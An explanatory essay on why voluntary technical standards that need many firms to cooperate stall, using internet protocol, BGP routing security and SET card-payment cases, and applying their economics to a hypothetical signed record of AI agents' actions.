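# Why voluntary technical standards that need many firms stall: integration costs, fee disputes and AI safety standards

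## What a multi-party standard asks of each firm

A technical standard is a published specification for building something or carrying out a procedure, so that separate firms can do it the same way. Railway gauge is the usual example, because track of two different widths does not make a usable line. A voluntary standard is one that no law obliges a firm to follow. ANSI (2022), the US national standards institute, explains that the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade uses "standard" for documents with which compliance is not mandatory, and "technical regulation" for the mandatory kind. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core protocols, also treats its standards as voluntary. According to *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004), the IETF does not try to mandate or police the use of a standard, which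 describes how to do a thing for anyone who claims to be doing it that way.

Formal standards bodies write many of these documents. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission and the International Telecommunication Union. These bodies work by consensus under fixed procedures, and governments recognise the results. The process is slow, and Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, put the time for an ISO standard at 18 to 36 months. Formal status does not make a standard binding. ASTM International, a formal body founded in 1898, calls its standards strictly voluntary, though US agencies often choose to use them in regulation or procurement.

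Industry consortia, groups of firms with a shared problem, write other standards. *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid* (Gupta, 2024) gives the example of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which wrote a standard for recording where a digital image or video came from. Adobe, Arm, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic initially led the coalition. The IETF fits neither description well. Ten Oever and Moriarty point out that it has no board of directors, members or dues, and anyone may take part.

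A single firm can also set a standard by doing something that others copy. Twitter introduced verification marks for accounts, and Facebook and Instagram followed. But nobody keeps the contents of such a standard consistent. Many AI companies publish "model cards", short documents describing how they trained and tested a model, but Gupta found that each company chose what to include, and that Meta had disclosed the pre-training data for its first LLaMA model but not for Llama 2.

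### From publication to use

After a standard is published, engineers still have to write software that follows it, firms have to install that software and switch it on, and somebody has to rely on the result. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) lists three corresponding signs of failure: no mainstream implementations, no deployment, and no use. Adoption means working use, so a vendor's announcement of support does not count, nor does a product that ships with the feature turned off. Because every new protocol shows all three signs at first, Thaler and Aboba advise waiting, perhaps five to ten years, before calling one a failure.

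There is little evidence on how widely firms use AI standards. Gupta counted almost 300 of these standards in one public database in April 2024 and found it hard to establish whether the industry had adopted them. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts, including people who write standards and people whose firms would have to follow them, and heard that adoption was low, with a few exceptions such as ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. They also note that no public dataset records who adopts which standard. The finding of low adoption therefore rests on the interviewees' impressions, which no count has confirmed.

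A standard has stalled when firms endorsed the finished version years ago but too few use it for it to work. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) describes a clear case. Explicit Congestion Notification lets a router warn of congestion by marking packets, where previously the only signal was a lost packet. The IETF standardised it in 2001. Some home routers crashed when they received marked packets, firewalls began stripping the marks or dropping the packets, and deployment stopped. In the late 2000s, Linux and Windows servers began accepting the mechanism whenever a client requested it, which carried no risk for the server. Support among the top million web servers rose from near zero in 2008 to 11% in 2011, 30% in 2012 and 65% in late 2014.

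The mechanism needs the client, the server and the devices between them to cooperate, so a count of servers alone can make adoption look more successful than it is. When Thaler wrote in 2017, work to make ordinary clients request the mechanism by default was still under way. He reported a hope that clients and servers would reach critical mass, the number of adopters beyond which others join without payment or pressure, and so give network operators a reason to mark packets.

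### Three burdens

A firm that considers a standard faces three kinds of burden, and they call for different answers.

Integration cost is what the firm spends on its own systems and staff to implement and run the standard. It is easy to understimate because the code may cost less than the other changes. Thaler and Aboba also count new hardware, retraining, and interference with tools the firm already relies on. They give the example of IPsec, which interferes with network operators' inspection tools by encrypting internet traffic.

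A fee is a payment to someone else for using the standard: membership dues, patent royalties, audit charges, or the price of certification, which is an outside body's statement that a product or firm meets the standard. The Wireless Application Protocol, an early attempt to bring web pages to mobile phones, carried royalties on two patents and a US$27,000 entrance fee for taking part in its upkeep. It also needed special equipment at the phone company and gave users a poor experience, so the fees can't fully explain why it did poorly. For IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, the regional registries that hand out addresses cut their fees and in some cases provided training, but Thaler finds little to suggest that either had a significant effect. Lower fees did not give firms the business case that they said in surveys they lacked.

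The third burden is the revenue or control a firm gives up. Multicast sends one copy of a video stream and lets routers duplicate it along the way. Many network providers charged customers for the bandwidth they used, so installing multicast would reduce those providers' revenue. A loss of control is harder to value in money. When the IETF changed its rules for web addresses in non-Latin scripts, browser makers worried that users would blame the browser if a familiar address stopped working or led to a fraudulent site. They were unwilling to depend on a fix that needed other organisations to act.

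### One firm or a chain

Some standards benefit a firm even if it adopts them alone. Network address translation, for example, lets many devices share one internet address. It immediately benefits whoever installs it and needs nobody else's agreement, not even the internet provider's. Multicast between networks, by contrast, needed support from every router on the path from sender to receiver. Those routers belonged to different companies, and the main benefit went to the applications at the ends.

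Multicast is a multi-party standard, meaning that its benefit depends on several kinds of independent firm each doing their part. Such a standard can stall because of a coordination problem, in which each firm would adopt if enough others did, but none gains by going first, so all of them wait. It can also stall because of free-riding, in which a firm benefits from other firms' adoption without bearing the cost of its own. A free-riding firm may hold out even after all the others have adopted. Reassuring firms that others will adopt can solve the coordination problem, but it doesn't reduce free-riding and may increase it.

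Sometimes one firm pays for a standard and another gains from it. The firm that gains can compensate the one that loses (a side payment). A rule can also move losses onto whichever party has not adopted the standard (a liability shift). A gatekeeper, a firm that others must go through to reach customers, can require them to adopt the standard before giving them access.

### The firms around an AI agent

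AI systems now reach customers through a chain of data providers, foundation model developers, firms that fine-tune those models, and deployers (Yoo 2026, *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*). Yoo argues that standards determine which firm handles which function, and that no firm can trust another's work without an agreed measure to check it against.

Four kinds of firm matter most when the system is an AI agent, which takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. An AI developer trains the model and often writes the software that turns its output into actions. A frontier developer is one that trains the most capable general-purpose models. A cloud provider owns the computers on which the agent runs, and so controls storage, clocks and access. A tool vendor sells the software or service that the agent calls, such as a payment system or a booking site, and decides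 which requests to fulfil. The deploying business uses the agent, chooses the suppliers and answers to its own customers. One company can have several of these roles, as Google does by developing models, renting out computing and selling software that agents call.

Suppose a consortium publishes a specification for a signed record of every action an AI agent takes, which requires work from the developer, the cloud provider and the tool vendor. When a travel company's agent decides to cancel a hotel booking, the developer's software records which agent is acting, for whom, and what it is about to do. It then signs the entry with a cryptographic key so that any later change by an outsider can be detected. The cloud provider stores the entry and adds its own time-stamp, which stops the developer from secretly rewriting or backdating it. The hotel's booking system, which fills the tool vendor's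 role here, checks the signature and the time-stamp before it cancels anything.

| Firm | What it must do | What it gives up | When it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Produce and sign each record | Privacy about its agents' mistakes | When customers demand proof of what an agent did |
| Cloud provider | Store and time-stamp each record | Freedom to delete data on its own schedule | When someone pays for the storage |
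| Tool vendor | Check each record before acting | Sales to agents that arrive without one | When most agents carry records |
| Deploying business | Choose suppliers that comply | Some choice of supplier | At the first dispute over an agent's action |

The tool vendor is in the worst position. If it requires records from the first day, it turns away nearly every agent that calls, but its checks won't stop anything if it accepts agents without records.

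Complete protection depends on three kinds of firm, so coverage falls quickly when only some firms of each kind take part. Let *d* be the share of agent actions that come from developers who sign, *c* the share that run on clouds that store the record, and *t* the share that go to tool vendors who check it. If the three are independent, the share of actions with complete protection is *d* × *c* × *t*. If each share were 50%, a figure invented for illustration, 12.5% of actions would have complete protection. For half of all actions to have it, each share would have to be about 79%.

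Adoption probably isn't independent across the three kinds of firm. Complete protection could be as high as 50% of traffic, if the same half passes through all three kinds of adopter, or as low as zero, if the adopters never deal with one another. Recruiting firms that already do business together therefore fully protects more traffic than recruiting the same number at random.

### A first checklist

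The most useful general guidance on whether a protocol will spread comes from the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that works alongside the IETF. The Board published Thaler and Aboba's study as RFC 5218 and Thaler's later one as RFC 8170. RFC 8170 carries a notice that the IETF does not endorse it, so it is best read as the Board's advice.

Thaler and Aboba compared eight cases and identified seven factors in a protocol's early success. The most important are that the protocol meets a real need, with benefits that exceed costs, ideally for every organisation that has to change something, and that it can be deployed incrementally, so early adopters gain something even if the rest of the internet ignores it. Free code, an open specification and freedom from legal or financial restrictions come next, and they tend to decide between otherwise equal rivals. Early on, an open process for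 maintaining the specification matters less, and good technical design matters very little.

The cases support that last finding. WEP, the first security scheme for wireless networks, was poorly designed and relied partly on a cipher that was not open. It still spread, because it offered protection when there was no alternative and each network could turn it on independently. WEP also shows that a standard's focus on security does not prevent its adoption, though it helped that the people who configured WEP were the people it protected.

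The signed record does badly on both leading factors, because the tool vendor's costs come early and its benefits late, and no firm gets the full value by adopting it alone. One promising niche is a company that is developer, cloud provider and tool vendor at once, which could run the whole scheme within its own products and sell the result to cautious customers. Thaler and Aboba recommend looking for such a niche and then removing any complexity it does not need.

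Thaler adds what a plan for the change should contain:

- an account of what firms already have in use
- the incentives of each party, including any that oppose the change
- phases, with a test for moving from one to the next
- a way to measure success
- a fallback if the change fails
- a means of telling the parties about the plan and hearing their objections

On World IPv6 Day, competing companies switched on IPv6 together, so none risked losing customers to a rival if something broke. They had agreed beforehand to switch it off at the end of the day, but some found no problems and left it on.

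The checklist draws its factors from hand-picked cases whose outcomes were already known, and nobody has tested it on new ones. Its source reports that some designs failed despite having success factors and others succeeded without them. Most of the cases also concern protocols that let machines work together, and Roberts and Ziosi observe that firms need little encouragement to adopt such standards, because compatibility opens markets to them. Standards that limit harm to others usually need pressure from regulators, customers or reputation. The signed record has a shared format, but its purpose is to limit harm, so the checklist may well overstate its chances of success.

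The item on incentives is the most open to abuse. Thaler warns that wishful thinking can distort such an analysis, and IPv6 is again an example. Some early advocates overstated its security and predicted that IPv4 addresses would run out years before they did. Some people who recognized these exaggerations concluded that the protocol itself lacked credibility.

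## Finding out whether anyone will move first

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) gives a simple model of how many firms must adopt before the rest will follow, which a list of each firm's incentives does not show. In the model, each firm pays a fixed cost to adopt. Its benefit depends on which other firms have adopted, and it never falls when another firm joins. A firm adopts once its benefit, given the current adopters, exceeds its cost.

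For a standard to spread, there must therefore be an order in which each firm finds it worthwhile to join once the firms before it have joined. If none will go first, the firms have a coordination problem, which Ozment and Schechter call the bootstrapping problem. Critical mass is the number of adopters at which the benefit of joining begins to exceed the cost.

That point depends on the shape of the benefit line. Under Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb for networks, each new member adds the same amount for every existing member. Ozment and Schechter preferred a curve proposed by Odlyzko and Tilly, in which each new member adds less than the one before. If both lines reach the same height at full adoption, the curve crosses the cost line earlier. A standard therefore needs fewer initial adopters to take hold when a firm's first few partners provide most of its benefit.

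Some firms may lose by adopting a standard no matter how many others join. Side payments could in principle compensate them, but Ozment and Schechter point out that the winners' gains are often spread across a very large number of users, which makes the money hard to collect. An authority could force the losers to adopt, but it would then have to pay their costs or face their resistance.

### A hundred firms and a cost of 40

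Suppose 100 travel companies each run booking agents and accept bookings from one another's agents. They are considering whether to adopt the signed record of agent actions. Adopting it costs a firm $40,000, and an adopter gains $1,000 for every other adopter whose records it can check. A firm that stays out gains nothing. These numbers are invented.

The first firm to adopt would spend 40 and gain nothing, so nobody starts. Yet if all 100 firms adopted, each would gain 99, for a net gain of 59 per firm and 5,900 in total.

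A sponsor could pay firms to join one at a time. The first needs 40 to cover its shortfall. The second already has one partner, so it needs 39. The payment falls by 1 with each firm until the fortieth needs only 1, for a total of 820. The 41st firm has 40 partners and exactly breaks even, so under Ozment and Schechter's strict rule it might need a token payment as well. Every later firm gains by joining without a payment, and the total gain is 5,900.

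The total subsidy reaches 820 only because the firms join one by one. If 42 firms agreed to adopt on the same day, each would have 41 partners and would be better off by 1 without any subsidy. Such an agreement would still have costs, because someone has to recruit the firms, draft the terms and make sure that everyone complies.

A guarantee is another cheap option. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (Avramopoulos, 2016) studies games in which cooperation is worthwhile only if enough others cooperate, and proposes that an insurer cover the costs of those who cooperate. In the travel example, an insurer that promised to make up any adopter's shortfall would pay nothing if everyone joined. It would owe the most, 420, if adoption stopped at 20 or 21 firms. The paper also proposes an election backed by enforceable commitments, which resembles the 42-firm agreement.

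Firms differ in their costs and benefits, so anyone promoting a standard should ask each firm how many others, and which ones, must adopt before it will. The individual answers matter more than the average. If five firms answer 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, all five will adopt in turn. If the second firm answers 2 instead of 1, only the first will adopt. The promoter should discount the answers somewhat, because a firm that hopes for a subsidy has a reason to name a high number.

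### Ways to reach critical mass

Ozment and Schechter describe six strategies. Most of their examples come from internet security, including DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the directory that translates domain names into network addresses.

| Strategy | How it changes a firm's decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global mandate | Penalises every firm that stays out | None for DNSSEC, as no government can impose one worldwide |
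| Partial mandate | Penalises enough firms to reach critical mass | Card companies required online merchants to use HTTPS, the secure web protocol |
| Bundling | Adds a product that is useful early on | Records that help to detect forged email, alongside DNSSEC |
| Adoption within one organisation | Finds a firm large enough to benefit internally | Companies bought fax machines to connect their own offices |
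| Coordination | Brings a group in together | A financial-industry consortium coordinated technology adoption |
| Subsidy | Lowers the cost | The US government funded free DNSSEC software |

A strategy can succeed with its first group and go no further. HTTPS is ordinary today, but by 2006 the card companies' rule had not spread it much beyond merchants and banks. There were fewer than 300,000 of the certificates a secure site needs, compared with 40 million registered names in .com alone. Companies used IPsec, which encrypts internet traffic, to connect staff to the office network, but that gave outsiders no reason to install it. SSH, a secure way of logging in to a remote computer, did not need outsiders to adopt it, because people mostly log in to machines at their own organisation.

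Under a standard that proves who sent a message, recipients of unsigned messages face the same problem as the hotel when an agent arrives without a signed record. They cannot tell whether the message is forged or comes from an honest sender who has not adopted the standard. Rejecting unsigned messages does the most harm at the start, when few senders have adopted it.

Ozment and Schechter's remedy is a secure way to look up who has adopted a protocol, and they suggest that DNSSEC could carry that information. The equivalent for the signed record would be a trustworthy public list of developers who sign every action. The hotel could refuse any unsigned request that claimed to come from a listed developer and still accept unsigned requests from other developers. It would get some protection early without turning most agents away.

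### Why firms stay with a worse standard

The firms in Ozment and Schechter's model respond only to what others have already done. In *Standardization, Compatibility and Innovation* (1985), the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner modeled firms that look ahead. They found that the benefits of a shared standard cannot trap an industry in an inferior one if the firms have identical preferences and complete information.

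The travel example shows why. Suppose the firms decide in turn, and each can see what the earlier ones did. If 99 have adopted, the last will too, because it gains 99 for a cost of 40. The 99th firm can work this out, so it adopts if the 98 before it have. The same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, back to the first, which adopts because it knows everyone else will follow.

It breaks down when firms are unsure of one another. A travel company that suspects its rivals have higher costs, or less interest in checking agents, can't count on them to follow. Every firm might then wait, even though all would prefer the new standard. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia" and also considered how far communication between firms could overcome it.

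A year later, Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, took into account the systems that firms already use. When an industry has to change over gradually, early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the temporary costs of incompatibility. A travel company that moved first might have to run its old and new booking checks side by side for years, while the last to move would barely need to. An industry can also switch too readily and strand those who still depend on the old standard, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess momentum".

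If firms hesitate because they doubt that others will adopt the standard, public and binding commitments may be enough to persuade them. But if adopting early is expensive, the first firms will want compensation even when everybody expects the standard to succeed.

### Telling coordination from free-riding

In a variant of the example, signed records make fraud by agents less profitable everywhere, so each adoption gives 1 to all 100 firms, including those that have not adopted. Universal adoption is still worthwhile, because each firm would gain 100 at a cost of 40. But a firm's own decision to adopt adds only 1 to its own gain, however many others have adopted.

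Gains before paying the cost of 40, using the invented numbers:

| Other adopters | Coordination: stay out | Coordination: adopt | Free-riding: stay out | Free-riding: adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 41 |
| 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 | 100 |

Seeding works in the coordination case because the gain from adopting rather than staying out grows from 0 to 99 as more firms adopt, eventually exceeding the cost of 40. In the free-riding case the gain is always 1, so a sponsor would have to pay every firm 39, even after the first 40 had joined. Bringing in all 100 would take 3,900, and any firm that could later drop out and recover its costs would want to.

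An agreement among the firms is also harder to maintain, because every firm would rather benefit from it without joining. With 42 members, each member would be 2 better off than if nobody had adopted, while each outsider would be 42 better off at no cost.

Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, gives a general version of this test. He models computers that can infect their neighbours, and he separates two effects of other people's investment in security. Public externalities are the reduction in risk for those who have not invested, and private externalities are the reduction for those who have. The gap between the two is what matters to someone who is deciding whether to invest:

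*h*(*γ*) = *p*(0, *γ*) − *p*(1, *γ*)

Here *γ* is the share of the population that has invested, *p*(0, *γ*) is the chance of a loss without protection and *p*(1, *γ*) is the chance with it. A person who stands to lose *ℓ* invests if *ℓ* × *h*(*γ*) is greater than the cost. If *h* rises as more people invest, there may be a critical mass. If *h* falls, each new investor weakens the next person's reason to invest. In the free-riding example, *h* stays constant, so earlier adoption doesn't change the next person's reason to invest.

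Lelarge finds that better protection can produce worse incentives. If a product makes its owner completely immune to infection from others, *h* falls steadily as more people buy it, because each purchase makes unprotected people safer. With weaker protection, *h* can rise at first and fall later. In his example, each computer has ten neighbours on average, and an infected neighbour infects an unprotected machine 50% of the time and a protected one 10% of the time. Early investors then encourage others to invest, but once most people are protected, the rest can free-ride. A standard that works this way might need someone to recruit the first adopters and compel the last ones. In every version of the model, people left to themselves invest less than would be best for the group.

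A sponsor can apply the test by asking firms what they would gain by joining, and what they would gain by staying out, if half the industry adopted the standard. Asking the same questions about a tenth and nine-tenths of the industry will show whether the gap between the two gains grows with adoption. Firms will rarely have exact figures, but the direction of the change matters more than its size, at least when deciding whether to try seeding.

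### Two ways to secure internet routes

Internet routing allows a useful comparison because engineers have designed two security standards for it, and the incentives to adopt them are very different. The internet's tens of thousands of separately run networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to their neighbours which blocks of addresses they can reach, and the neighbours pass these announcements on. BGP itself doesn't check whether an announcement is true. In 2008 a network in Pakistan announced addresses that belonged to YouTube, and other networks sent it YouTube's traffic.

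Route-origin validation checks which network may announce a block of addresses. It relies on the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a system of certificates that links address blocks to their holders:

1. The regional registry that allocated a block of addresses certifies the holder.
2. The holder signs a statement naming the network that may announce the block.
3. Operators elsewhere download these statements and verify them.
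4. When an announcement arrives, their routers compare it with the statements and can reject one that names the wrong network.

Path validation also checks the route that an announcement claims to have taken. BGPsec, the IETF's standard for this, builds a chain of signatures:

1. Each participating network obtains a key, certified through RPKI.
2. The network that holds the addresses signs its announcement and names the neighbour that will receive it.
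3. That neighbour adds its own signature, names the next network, and so on along the path.
4. The receiving network verifies every signature in the chain.

Origin validation is useful even when only some networks deploy it, because the networks between the signer and the checker don't have to take part. Once one operator signs a statement, any other operator can use it. An operator that checks announcements gets some protection for every address block whose holder has signed, whether or not its neighbours check too. Signing still helps only if someone checks, and vice versa. But the first operators to check can use every statement already published, and signing becomes worthwhile for an address holder once a few large networks check.

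RPKI offers limited protection, however, because an attacker can invent a path that ends at the rightful network, and the origin will look correct. *A Strategy for Transitioning to BGP Security* (Goldberg, Gill and Schapira, 2011) told network operators that many attacks would remain possible after RPKI, and that path validation was needed as well. It also acknowledged the operators' likely objection that path validation brings no security benefit until many other networks deploy it.

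BGPsec fully protects a path only if every network along it has adopted the standard. If half of all networks had adopted it at random, a path through four networks would have about a 6% chance of complete protection. An early adopter must also keep accepting unsigned routes or lose contact with most of the internet, so an attacker can send an unsigned one. Avramopoulos treats secure BGP as a coordination failure because adopting it alone is costly and brings no security, though he expects the benefits to rise quickly as more networks join.

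Adoption of the two standards fits these incentives. By 2024, address holders had signed statements for roughly half of the routes on IPv4, the older and larger part of the internet, and several of the biggest carriers were rejecting announcements that contradicted those statements. BGPsec, which the IETF published in 2017, was almost unused in live networks. The same gap probably remains in 2026. A count of signed statements overstates protection, though, because a statement has no effect where operators don't check it.

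### Seeding ten networks

Gill, Schapira and Goldberg's 2011 paper, *Let the Market Drive Deployment*, used a map of about 36,000 networks to simulate whether a few large networks could have started the adoption of path validation. They proposed that a network with path validation should choose a fully secured route whenever two routes were otherwise equally good. Internet service providers could then win traffic, and therefore revenue, by offering secure routes. The proposal relied on this incentive because they did not expect operators to adopt path validation for the sake of security.

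The simulation started with ten adopters, five large sources of content (Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Akamai and Limelight) and five major carriers (Sprint, Verizon, AT&T, Level 3 and Cogent). In each round, a provider adopted if it expected that doing so would increase its customer traffic by at least 5%, a threshold that represented the cost of adoption. Each adopting provider then gave its smallest customers, networks with no customers of their own, a cheap version that signs their announcements but doesn't check anyone else's. These networks made up 85% of the map.

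By the end of the simulation, 85% of networks had adopted the standard and 65% of paths were secure. In one example of how adoption spread, Sprint could reach a small network through either of two rival providers, over equally good routes. The provider without Sprint's traffic adopted the standard and won that traffic. A few rounds later, the other provider had lost enough traffic to competitors that it adopted too.

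Early adopters carried more traffic at first but lost the advantage as their rivals caught up, and only 8% of providers finished more than 5% above where they began. Providers that never adopted ended 13% down on average. In Lelarge's terms, the gap between joining and staying out opened largely because staying out became worse. The equivalent for the signed record would be agents that, among equally suitable hotels, prefer one that checks records.

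The result depends heavily on low costs. When providers required a 50% increase in traffic, even 200 well-connected early adopters brought in only 53% of networks, and nearly all of those were small networks using the cheap version. When providers required an increase of at least 10%, the five best-connected carriers influenced adoption more than 200 networks chosen at random. Under one measure of revenue, some providers could gain by switching path validation off again.

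Randy Bush, a network engineer, objected that the economics were wrong because traffic between providers often costs more than it earns, and providers who play such games usually try to shed traffic. Goldberg and Schapira replied in *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics* (Goldberg, 2011), which reused Bush's title. They pointed out that many providers charge by volume, and said their strategy requires only that most providers earn some revenue from carrying customers' traffic. They also repeated the original paper's caution that the model cannot predict what would happen in practice.

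The simulation is therefore evidence that seeding could work if adoption were cheap, providers competed for traffic and networks followed the tie-breaking rule, but it doesn't show that real networks met those conditions. BGPsec's later history doesn't settle whether seeding would work either, because it wasn't a trial of the full plan, which included seeding, subsidies and a low-cost version for small networks.

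### Who controls the certificates

Bush thought the main obstacle was that RPKI would give power over routing to bodies that do not run networks. Operators had traditionally decided for themselves which other operators to trust, whereas RPKI relies on certificates from the regional registries that allocate internet addresses. The Internet Governance Project, a group that studies who controls the internet's shared systems, agreed that the problem was partly institutional. It argued that RPKI ties address allocation to traffic routing, and pointed to disputes among registries, providers and ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names and numbers, over who would have authority over whom.

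Seeding does little to address this loss of control. An operator that distrusts its registry has no reason to trust it more because other operators have signed up, and it may have more to fear as adoption grows. If a registry withdraws a certificate today, the route usually becomes unsigned, and most networks still accept unsigned routes. If nearly every operator adopted and networks began to reject unsigned routes, the same withdrawal could cut an operator off.

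Bush's own account, however, weakens this argument as an explanation for BGPsec's failure to spread. He says origin validation and BGPsec depend on the same hierarchy of certificates. If distrust of the registries were the main obstacle, it should have held back both, but origin validation has spread widely. BGPsec's need for every network on a path to take part explains the difference better.

Distrust may still explain why origin validation took so long, or why some operators refused it while others signed. In North America, the registry's legal terms and fees gave operators more specific grounds for complaint. Bush and the Internet Governance Project reported the debates of 2011 but did not survey operators' reasons, so it is uncertain how much delay distrust caused. The signed record would raise the same issue once someone had to decide who issues the developers' keys and who may revoke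 them. A developer could reasonably refuse to adopt the record until it knew the answer, even if every other firm had joined.

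## Costing the integration and deciding who bears it

Critical mass models represent a firm's cost of adopting a standard as a single number. Calculating that number requires adding up the costs separately for each kind of firm.

An account for one party needs five lines of cost:

- one-off engineering, including tests and certification
- hardware
- running costs, such as storage, support staff and replacement keys
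- slower service
- lost sales, when customers give up on a longer or unfamiliar process

A firm weighs these costs against the gain, which may be new revenue or avoided losses. It can price engineering, hardware and running costs from quotations and payroll, but the other items are harder to estimate because they depend on how customers and criminals respond. US shops had this difficulty in 2015, when they were deciding whether to install terminals for chip cards. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, merchants could work out the cost of switching fairly easily but found it much harder to estimate the fraud losses they would have to bear if they didn't switch.

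Each entry should record a cost or gain relative to what the firm would do without the standard. If the firm already has a cheap safeguard, only the improvement on that safeguard is a gain. The firm should also spread one-off costs over the years it expects to use the system. Payments between the parties belong in each firm's own account, but they cancel out in the total for all parties.

Here are invented accounts for the signed record of agent actions, in millions of dollars a year:

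| | AI developer | Cloud provider | Tool vendors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off engineering, spread over five years | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| Hardware | 1 | 12 | 1 | 14 |
| Running costs | 3 | 11 | 3 | 17 |
| Slower service | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Lost sales | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Total cost | 10 | 30 | 15 | 55 |
| Gain | 60 | 10 | 5 | 75 |
| Net | 50 | −20 | −10 | 20 |

The record is worth 20 overall, yet the cloud provider and the tool vendors would both lose by adopting it.

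### Why fixed costs weigh most on small firms

Much of the engineering cost is the same whether a firm handles a thousand transactions or a million. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that any hotel business must spend $40,000 to connect its booking system to the signed record. In the first year, a chain that takes 2 million bookings from AI agents pays 2 cents a booking, while an inn that takes 2,000 pays $20. If each checked booking saves 50 cents in disputes, a hotel needs 80,000 of them to recover the cost.

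The single column for tool vendors can therefore mislead, because a group that loses 10 in total may contain a few large vendors that gain and many small ones that lose heavily. A payment for each booking would reward the chain and do almost nothing for the inn. A fixed grant would help the inn more, as would shared software that spreads one engineering bill over many small hotels.

### Dividing a surplus of 20

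The developer could make the record worthwhile for everyone by paying the cloud provider at least 20 and the tool vendors at least 10. It would lose money if it paid more than 50 in total, so the parties will argue over the 20 between the minimum of 30 and that limit.

Four rules for dividing the cost leave the parties with these net results:

| Rule | AI developer | Cloud provider | Tool vendors |
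|---|---|---|---|
| Costs lie where they fall | 50 | −20 | −10 |
| Equal shares of the cost | 41.67 | −8.33 | −13.33 |
| Shares in proportion to gain | 16 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Shapley value | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

If the parties split the cost equally, each would pay 18.33, which is more than either the cloud provider or the tool vendors would gain. The vendors would also do worse than if they had paid only their own costs.

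Splitting the cost in proportion to gain avoids this. The total cost of 55 is about 73% of the total gain of 75, so each party pays 73% of what it gains. The developer bears 44. It spends 10 on its own systems and transfers 22.67 to the cloud provider and 11.33 to the vendors. Whenever a standard's total gain exceeds its total cost, this rule leaves every party that gains something better off.

Its weakness is that each party has a reason to understate its gain. If the developer claimed to gain only 40, the declared gains would total 55, the same as the total cost. The developer would then pay 40 and keep the whole surplus of 20, while the others broke even. Costs are easier to check than gains because a cloud provider, for example, can show invoices for its storage, though it may still exaggerate its costs.

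The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, gives each party the value it adds by joining, averaged over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. When all three parties have a veto, there is no value until the last one joins, and its arrival adds 20. Each party comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each receives a third of 20, or 6.67.

To reach that result, the developer would have to pay out 43.33, with 26.67 going to the cloud provider and 16.67 to the vendors. The vendors would receive more than they spend. The developer might well object to paying them a profit, but without their checks it would lose its own gain of 60.

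The equal split also depends on each party having a real veto. If either of two cloud providers could do the work at the same cost, each provider would receive only 1.67 under the Shapley value, while the developer and the vendors as a group would receive 8.33 each. Open competition could reduce the cloud providers' surplus to zero. Tool vendors have a similar problem, because there are many of them and a single hotel has no veto. Vendors have a veto only if they bargain as a group or if the record is useless without nearly all of them.

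### What SET required

Payment cards are a good test of these ideas because the industry tried several times to get buyers, shops and banks to install security technology, and divided the work differently each time.

In the mid-1990s Visa was developing a specification for card payments over the internet with Microsoft, while MasterCard was developing another with IBM and others. The two networks announced a single standard, Secure Electronic Transaction (SET), on 1 February 1996, according to Visa's account, reprinted in American Banker's *An Introduction to SET and Its Properties*. The first full version followed in the summer of 1997.

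Jarupunphol and Mitchell describe in *The Future of SET* how a purchase worked. The buyer's computer encrypted the order so that only the merchant could read it, encrypted the card details so that only the merchant's bank could read them, and then signed both. The merchant passed the card details to its bank without being able to read them, so a thief who broke into the merchant's server would find no card numbers. The bank then asked the card issuer to approve the payment.

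Every party had something to install. The buyer needed a "wallet" program, a pair of cryptographic keys and a certificate from the bank that issued the card. The merchant needed its own certificate, special software and enough computing power to run it. The merchant's bank needed a gateway between the internet and the card network. The issuer had to certify its cardholders and help them when something went wrong.

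Banks and merchants expected less fraud, and merchants also hoped for lower fees. Buyers had the most unfamiliar task but gained the least. A security executive pointed out in American Banker's *Electronic Commerce* that US law already limited a cardholder's loss from fraud to $50.

Shops also had an alternative in Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), the encryption behind HTTPS, which came with ordinary web browsers. SSL protected card details on their way to the merchant but did not show whether the buyer was the real cardholder. Because they already had SSL, many merchants saw little reason to pay for SET. The new-media director of the clothing retailer J. Crew told a reporter, "I don't think we need it."

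Some merchants did have a serious fraud problem. An IBM executive said some reported losing between 10% and 50% of their online sales, though IBM was selling SET software and had a reason to stress the worst cases. The Australian bookseller Dymocks had very few disputed charges and preferred to accept a small risk rather than make buying harder for its customers.

### What merchants and banks said about cost

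Chase Manhattan tried SET with Wal-Mart and 25 of the bank's own employees. The journalist Roberts (1998) reported in *On your mark, get SET, wait!* that even in this small pilot, products that complied with the standard did not always work together. Customer service was another unexpected expense. If a payment failed, the fault might lie in the wallet, the merchant's gateway, the bank's gateway or the customer's modem, and Chase could not just tell the customer it was someone else's problem. The bank would not give figures, but said SET would cost "a lot more" than it had expected.

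SET also slowed service. Roberts put transaction times at up to 90 seconds. American Banker's *SET Is Nearly Ready to Go, But Will It Ignite the Marketplace?* quotes an engineer who said SET needed six of the most demanding cryptographic operations per purchase, against one for SSL, and that the extra load heavily burdened the merchant's server. His company sold equipment to speed up those operations. A study for SETCo, the body that managed the standard, found that merchants could solve the problem at reasonable expense. The engineer's company and SETCo both had an interest in how serious the problem appeared, but neither source denied that SET needed more computing power.

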